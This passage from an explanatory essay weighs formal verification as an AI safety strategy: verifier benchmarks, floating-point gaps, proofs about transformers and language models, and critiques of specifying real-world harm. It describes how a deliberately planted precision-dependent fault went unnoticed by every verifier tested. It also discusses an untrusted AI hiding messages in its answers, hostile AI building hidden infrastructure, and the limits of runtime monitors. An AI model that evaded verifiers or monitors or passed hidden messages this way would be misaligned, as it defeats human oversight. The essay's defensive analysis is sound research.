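| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

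For the first network, the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy is 17.5 percentage points. Timeouts can account for at most 6.6 of these, so most of the gap comes from images that have a counterexample nearby. The wide version classifies more images correctly, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower and its timeout rate is more than twice as high. It may be just as robust as the standard network, but the verifier ran out of time before it could prove this.

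When the allowed change grows to 8/255, which is still small for a picture, ordinary accuracy falls to about 57 percent, and barely a third of the images are both classified correctly and provably robust.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Most verifiers prove facts about an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, so their results can depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating point, for example, calculating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right can give 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

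Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to hide a fault from verifiers. They added a few nodes to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that it worked normally in 64-bit arithmetic, with 98.11 percent accuracy, but gave wrong answers in 32-bit arithmetic, where its accuracy was 0.11 percent. They tested eight verifiers, some in more than one configuration, with a fault of this kind set to appear at a precision other than the verifier's own, and all of them missed it.

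A verifier that accounts for its own rounding is still vulnerable, because its proof covers the ideal network rather than the deployed one. Szász and colleagues argue that bound propagation could give a valid guarantee if it used the deployed network's exact precision and order of operations. This requires hardware and software that always calculate in the same order, which many graphics processors do not.

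The attack requires someone to build in the fault, but rounding can also accidentally make a true theorem fail in floating-point arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at the next larger number they try. When they translated 208 competition instances with known counterexamples into C code, the counterexamples for two no longer worked.

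One remedy is to verify the code itself with tools built for ordinary software, but the methods that model the arithmetic correctly currently scale worst. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11 percent, a wrong one for 3 percent, and no verdict for the rest.

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The competition's table of incorrect results lists 955 for a new tool called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that a tool's proofs are wrong. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

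A low error count does not mean that a tool's proofs are right, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, which estimates a network's range by sampling and optimisation, reported 204 specifications as proved. The table records two errors for it, though its own developer calls such verdicts unsound. It helps that a few benchmarks have answers known in advance or counterexamples hidden on purpose. In the longer term, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Claude's software proofs already can be.

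### What researchers can certify about language models

Transformers are hard to verify largely because of *attention*, the operation by which a model combines information from different tokens. Attention gives each token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. The conversion, called softmax, divides e^s for each score s by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. Every weight therefore depends on every score, and linear bounds approximate softmax poorly.

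*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Suppose each score can vary independently within a known range, and the verifier must find the lowest possible softmax-weighted average of fixed values. The lowest average occurs when tokens with low values have their highest scores and tokens with high values have their lowest. With K tokens sorted by value, the verifier only has to try K + 1 cut-offs between the two groups, instead of all 2^K combinations of highest and lowest scores. For two tokens with values 0 and 1, and scores between 0 and 1, the lowest average is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

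The method was tested on small image classifiers. For a network that tells a handwritten 0 from a 1, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust rose from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. For a network that handles all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. The bound is exact for a single attention operation, but it treats the scores as independent. In a real model they all depend on the same input, so the bound loses information, just as simple bounds did with x and −x. Each proof also covers only small changes to one image, whereas a proof over all prompts would have to cover every possible sequence of tokens.

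The safeNLP benchmark involves language, but its proofs cover only a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier works on 30 of them. Each specification covers a box just large enough to contain several rewordings of one sentence, so other rewordings may fall outside it.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, work with complete models of up to several billion parameters by considering one prompt at a time and asking how likely the model is to give a harmful response to it. An "oracle" decides what counts as harmful. It can be a person, another model or, as in several of their experiments, a list of forbidden words.

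A language model picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes, so its possible responses form a tree. If a first token has probability 0.01, and a second token that makes the response harmful then has probability 0.001, the total probability of harm is at least 0.00001. The algorithm looks for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities to get a lower bound on the total. It uses rules of thumb to choose where to look, and a bad choice can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

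For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta, ordinary sampling found no harmful response within a budget of 1,000 tokens. With the same budget, the algorithm proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 in 10 million. Such a lower bound is useful for finding faults, but it cannot show that a model is safe. The upper bound in the same experiment was 5.2 percent, a statistical bound with 95 percent confidence. By the formula Nazeri and colleagues use, an upper bound of one in a million would require about 3.7 million harmless responses in a row, and it would apply only to that prompt and that definition of harm.

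### Shorter proofs through interpretability

General-purpose verifiers don't use what a network has learned. Researchers who understand how a network computes its outputs might be able to prove more about it with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

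For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof would run the network on all 17 million lists. A proof can be much shorter if it relies on an explanation of how the network works, for example that it pays most attention to the largest number, because the proof can then cover many lists at once. In a comparison of 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave better bounds.

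Unlike proofs of local robustness, these proofs cover every possible input, so they are closer in form to a guarantee over all prompts. But the task has a right answer that anyone can write down. An explanation also never accounts for every weight exactly, so the proof has to use worst-case bounds for whatever is left over, and the errors add up. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues made progress on a related difficulty in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) by explaining a whole layer of ReLUs as a way of approximating an integral. Their networks were also small transformers, trained to add numbers on a clock face. Whether this approach can scale depends on how fast the unexplained remainder grows in a large model.

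### Systems designed to be verifiable

Supporters of the second programme also respond to the scaling problem by proposing to build systems that are easy to verify, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. Certified training is a mild version of this approach, while Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with proved code is a radical one. A common objection to the radical version is that verification is impossible in principle. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), and similar results hold for most other questions about what programs do.

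Turing's theorem applies only to methods that must work for every program. Tegmark and Omohundro's chip does not need such a method, because it runs only programs that come with a valid proof. It will reject some harmless programs, but it never has to decide a case that nobody can prove.

The theorem also does not apply to a fixed ReLU network with bounded inputs. Such a network always finishes after the same number of steps, and a verifier could in principle check every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. The problem is therefore decidable, and the obstacle is the NP-completeness described earlier. Verifying a language model with a limit on the length of its responses is also decidable, but brute force is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens, there are 10^640 possible responses to each prompt.

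Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a result that is harder to set aside, because it applies even to systems that may answer "don't know". Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

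Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be safe, trusted and as capable as a human at once. In the simplest version of the argument, a system A judges whether programs always stop. Someone writes a program that runs A on its own code. If A answers that the program stops, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system cannot answer that the program stops, because that answer would be false. So the program does stop, and a human who assumes that A is safe can prove this, although A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, to finding paths through graphs, and to systems that give accurate probabilities instead of definite answers.

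The theorem rules out a verifier that people trust completely and that can also prove everything they can. It is a weaker objection to the plan for verifiable systems than its title suggests. It defines "safe" as truthful, but a truthful system can still do harm, and a system can make mistakes while staying within physical limits. Under its definition of "AGI", a system fails to qualify if there is a single problem it cannot solve, even one constructed from its own code for that purpose. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the result does not apply to looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice. An autopilot or a firewall does not need to evaluate a program that quotes its own verifier. Neither theorem settles the practical question of whether designers can build something as capable as today's language models in a provable form.

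## Whether a specification can capture a real-world hazard

Even an infinitely fast verifier would need a specification to check. Engineers could write specifications for the ACAS Xu networks because sensors already measured the danger as numbers. The condition "the intruder is straight ahead and approaching" translates into limits on a distance, two angles and two speeds, and the requirement "do not advise clear of conflict" translates into a comparison of output scores. Geometry connects both to a collision. Even so, Katz and colleagues decided that one of their ten properties was faulty.

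### Why image classifiers got a narrower specification

Suppose a neural network in a car must report a pedestrian whenever a camera image shows one. The specification would have to define, in terms of pixel values, every image that shows a pedestrian, including people in the rain, behind a parked van or pushing bicycles. Nobody has such a definition. Developers train networks for tasks whose rules they cannot write down, and anyone who had this definition could run it as a program instead of the network.

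Local robustness avoids the problem by using a person's label for one photograph and extending it only to images whose pixels differ slightly. This is precise, but it covers very little of what a driver means by noticing a pedestrian. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by much more, and the specification no longer covers the new image. A network is also locally robust if it labels the pedestrian a lamp post in the original photograph and in every slightly altered version. Certified accuracy excludes that case by counting only images that the network classifies correctly.

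VNN-LIB, the common specification language in the annual neural network verification competition, expresses constraints on a network's numerical inputs and outputs, so a specification written in it cannot refer directly to a real-world object such as a pedestrian.

Engineers could instead specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it never comes within a metre of a pedestrian while moving. A pedestrian is then an object with a position and a speed, so geometry is useful again. But the proof requires a mathematical description of how people walk, how tyres grip a wet road and how a camera turns a street scene into pixels. This description is a world model in the guaranteed safe AI framework, and someone has to show that it is accurate.

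### Trying to rule out harmful biological advice

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a language model never gives harmful biological advice. The input set can be defined in one line as every sequence of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, even though it contains more than 10^5,000 prompts. The output set should contain every response that gives no harmful biological advice, but there is no formula for "harmful".

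A list of forbidden words, like those Nazeri and colleagues used, could serve as a specification. But it would block a public-health leaflet that names a disease and allow dangerous instructions that refer to the disease by a nickname.

A trained classifier is a more plausible substitute. Let h(p, r) be its score for response r to prompt p, with scores of 0.5 or more counting as harmful. The specification is then that h(p, r) < 0.5 for every allowed prompt and every response the model can produce. This is a genuine specification because a computer can calculate every term. Proving it would show that the model never produces a response the classifier flags. To conclude that the model never gives harmful advice, the developer would also have to prove that the classifier flags every harmful response, which again requires a definition of "harmful".

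The theorem about the classifier is also easy to prove. The developer can add a filter that replaces every flagged response with a fixed refusal, chosen so that the classifier accepts it after any prompt. The combined system then meets the specification whatever the language model does, so nobody has to verify the model. Harmful advice can still get through if the classifier mistakenly accepts it. Testers can estimate how often this happens, but their estimate gives only statistical assurance about harm.

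Harm also depends on facts outside the text. The same laboratory protocol might help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Someone could split a dangerous question across ten accounts and receive ten responses that are each acceptable on its own. To cover these cases, the specification would have to describe who is asking, what they already know and what they will do next. Even then, a model that refuses every request would satisfy the specification, so the developer would need a second one for usefulness.

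### What a proof about Mars software left out

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) criticises the second programme, in particular the proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues. It mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that worry people are physical and social.

Dickson uses the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars as a test case. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer running the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure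 rate from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

This fairly illustrates how much a software proof can omit, but it does not show that the other risks are impossible to model. Dickson accepts that engineers can model them but calls the results estimates. He also cites the lack of precedents. A proof that a drone could never hurt anyone would be extremely valuable even without advanced AI, so he argues that some company would probably have one by now if such proofs were practical.

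Ammann, who answered Dickson and other critics in early 2025, argues that the choice is not just between certainty and estimates. The framework allows a proven bound on the probability of harm, such as the limit of 1 in 10 million per action in the earlier example. This answers the complaint that supporters expect certainty about the physical world. Dickson replied to similar points that attackers will look for any remaining weakness, so for a DNA synthesiser only a bound very close to zero is interesting. He also suspects that even a weak bound would require nearly as much modelling as a strong one.

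A probability bound is only as reliable as the model behind it. Suppose the modellers think there is a 1 percent chance that they have missed a route to the accident, and that this route would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 to each action. That possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk of each action, a hundred times the certified limit of 1 in 10 million.

### Whether a model can be rough and still support a proof

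Dickson thinks even a usable model for engineered DNA is far away. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single "minimal" cell, which is much simpler than a human one. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting data. Google scientists who mapped about a millionth of a human brain collected 1,400 terabytes, and at that rate a whole brain would need about a billion terabytes.

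Ammann's best reply is that a world model can be sound without being exact. If a vessel becomes dangerous above 80 degrees, a model that guarantees the temperature stays below 50 is good enough, even if it cannot predict the exact temperature. The model also needs only a range for the starting temperature. Bound propagation likewise limited the output of the two-ReLU network without an exact value for x. So complete starting data is required only for exact predictions, which many machines do not need.

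The reply helps much less with viruses. With present knowledge, a model guaranteed to include every harmful effect of an unfamiliar sequence would have to treat almost any such sequence as possibly dangerous, so the verifier would be sound but would block nearly everything. Human psychology has the same problem, since people can react to a message in so many ways that a bound covering every possible reaction would rule out very little.

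Ammann also gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber, but adding three simulated springs made the model accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot's success is evidence that rough models can work well, but it doesn't establish how wrong they can be.

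A monitor can catch some of the errors. In black-box simplex, a version of the design with a backup controller, the verifier only has to check that, for the next two steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover. This works well for a drone or a power grid, but a backup controller cannot recall a virus that has begun to spread or make someone forget dangerous instructions.

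*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring was also the only formal approach already in production use for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. However, monitoring's guarantees cover only the next step or the next few steps. In one of the studies, agents that handle transactions did not reliably complete their tasks safely even when most of the individually unsafe actions were blocked.

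### Whether physics already supplies the model

Omohundro gave a more ambitious answer in the discussion of Dickson's essay. He argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together already give physicists a complete formal account of everyday phenomena. Each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design, and some researchers are translating theirs into Lean. Designers can also choose systems that these models cover well.

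This counters Dickson's claim that the sciences have nothing like complete sets of rules, at least for fundamental physics. It does little to answer his examples, because knowing the laws does not make the calculation possible. One participant in the discussion, who agreed with Omohundro about the physics, estimated that direct calculations from the theory of quarks could handle nuclei with about two protons and neutrons in total, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. Scientists therefore use approximations for anything larger, and another participant objected that these are specific to each application and often rest on measurements. Engineers also build in large safety margins to suppress effects they cannot model.

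Those margins work partly because bridge designers want their bridges to stand. An adversary could search for a design that obeys every written rule and exploits a case the rules do not cover. The second programme is meant to withstand hostile AI, so the success of ordinary engineering rules supports it less than Omohundro suggests.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a library that tests programs on generated inputs, likes formal verification as one method among several. But he would rather spend the time asking directly which threats matter and why a system would or would not cause them.

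Ammann answers that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one requires people to write them down where others can inspect them. This is an advantage and could improve threat modelling, but inspectors would still have to work out which assumptions are missing. In a later exchange, Hatfield-Dodds also complained that supporters discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, and general AI when arguing that it is necessary. This criticism applies to the claim that the approach is "the only path to controllable AGI", but largely not to Ammann's narrower claim that it deserves serious investment and would not solve every AI risk.

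### Harm by a route outside the model

Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson both ridicule the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters reply that a synthesiser does not need such a proof. Their proposals include a more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

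That goal is much easier to specify. A rule could require the machine to reject any order that matches a listed genome beyond a fixed threshold. Comparing sequences is ordinary computing, so a verifier could show that the software applies the rule to every order. This answers the objection that a proof would need a simulation of the human body. But the rule would not stop an unlisted virus, or an altered one that falls below the threshold, and dangerous new designs were a large part of the worry about AI and biology.

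The same gap exists in software, even though every part of the environment is digital. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends a series of normal requests to an old MySQL server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. Programmers can prove that their program has no buffer overflows and always does what they intended. But to prove that it never harms another system, they would need a model of every system it might reach, including undiscovered faults. They could cut the program off from the internet, but then it could not do much of its work.

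Ammann describes a partial defence for cases where an untrusted AI might hide a harmful message in its answer. The verifier can require a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. This could work for a puzzle with a single solution, but not for a request for advice, which has many acceptable answers. Ammann suggests that limiting the AI's choice of answers might still be enough in some cases.

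In the discussion, Omohundro described narrower aims than the title of his paper with Tegmark suggests. He said he was focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that hardware does not leak cryptographic keys. When another participant pointed out that a hostile AGI could build its own hidden infrastructure, he called the problem potentially huge and said that the period before all AI runs on proven infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

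Using AI only as a tool for producing verified software leaves a related gap. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to remain better than explicit programs at some tasks, so the risks of machine-learning systems would remain too. He also thinks that limiting AI to a tool is an unstable safety measure, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by asking it in a loop for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. Omohundro would require a proof with every command. That would block unproved commands, but it requires a specification of what the robot may do around people.

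### Matching the proof to the machine

Even if all these problems were solved and a synthesiser came with a valid proof of safety, Dickson asks how the buyer would know that the proof describes that particular machine. The factory could have introduced a defect or a hidden circuit, and an inspector might have to take the machine apart to find it. The user of an online chatbot cannot even see which system is answering. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive, continuous inspection, and doubts that AI companies would agree to it.

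Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper sensors make hardware hard to alter after it leaves the factory, because they erase its keys if they are triggered. Buyers would still need some way to check that the manufacturer built the right machine.

### Whether the difficulty has moved to specifications

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications before it was too late. Omohundro cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and the software proofs and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show that they were right. Whether AI can help enough with models and specifications is now the more important question.

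Keles observes that people who work in formal verification used to ask how to prove something about a system and now ask what they can prove about it. Tolmach and Klaus discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had an AI model translate one of Anthropic's software kits into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, because formalising code makes people and AI models state their assumptions. But they say that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only the chosen formal model and specification.

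Mike Dodds opens Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) by distinguishing difficult problems from those that merely take a lot of work. Proving that a library does not crash was mostly a matter of work, which AI has greatly reduced. Defining harmful advice is difficult, and more computation does not obviously solve the problem.

The evidence on whether AI can write the specifications is mixed. Sosso and colleagues judged nearly all of Claude's specifications on their benchmark arguably valid, but the benchmark consisted of programming tasks with fairly clear requirements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when models translate ordinary language into formal language, the results usually have correct grammar but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation gives false assurance, and a proof checker cannot detect the error because it only checks whether the proof is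 valid. Some of the studies in that survey date back to 2022, so current models may translate more accurately.

Ammann proposes using AI to look for such mistakes by generating surprising consequences of a draft specification. A person might see, for example, that a rule against injuring anyone permits a robot to lock someone in a room. This should help when people can recognise a bad outcome, but it would not tell them whether an unfamiliar virus is harmful, because much of the missing knowledge has to come from laboratory experiments.

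Computer security has much better specifications. Engineers can state a requirement such as "this key never leaves the chip" in terms of the chip's signals, much as the ACAS Xu team could state theirs in distances and angles. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It presents verification as a way to secure substantial parts of the systems that train and run AI, but not to remove every risk.
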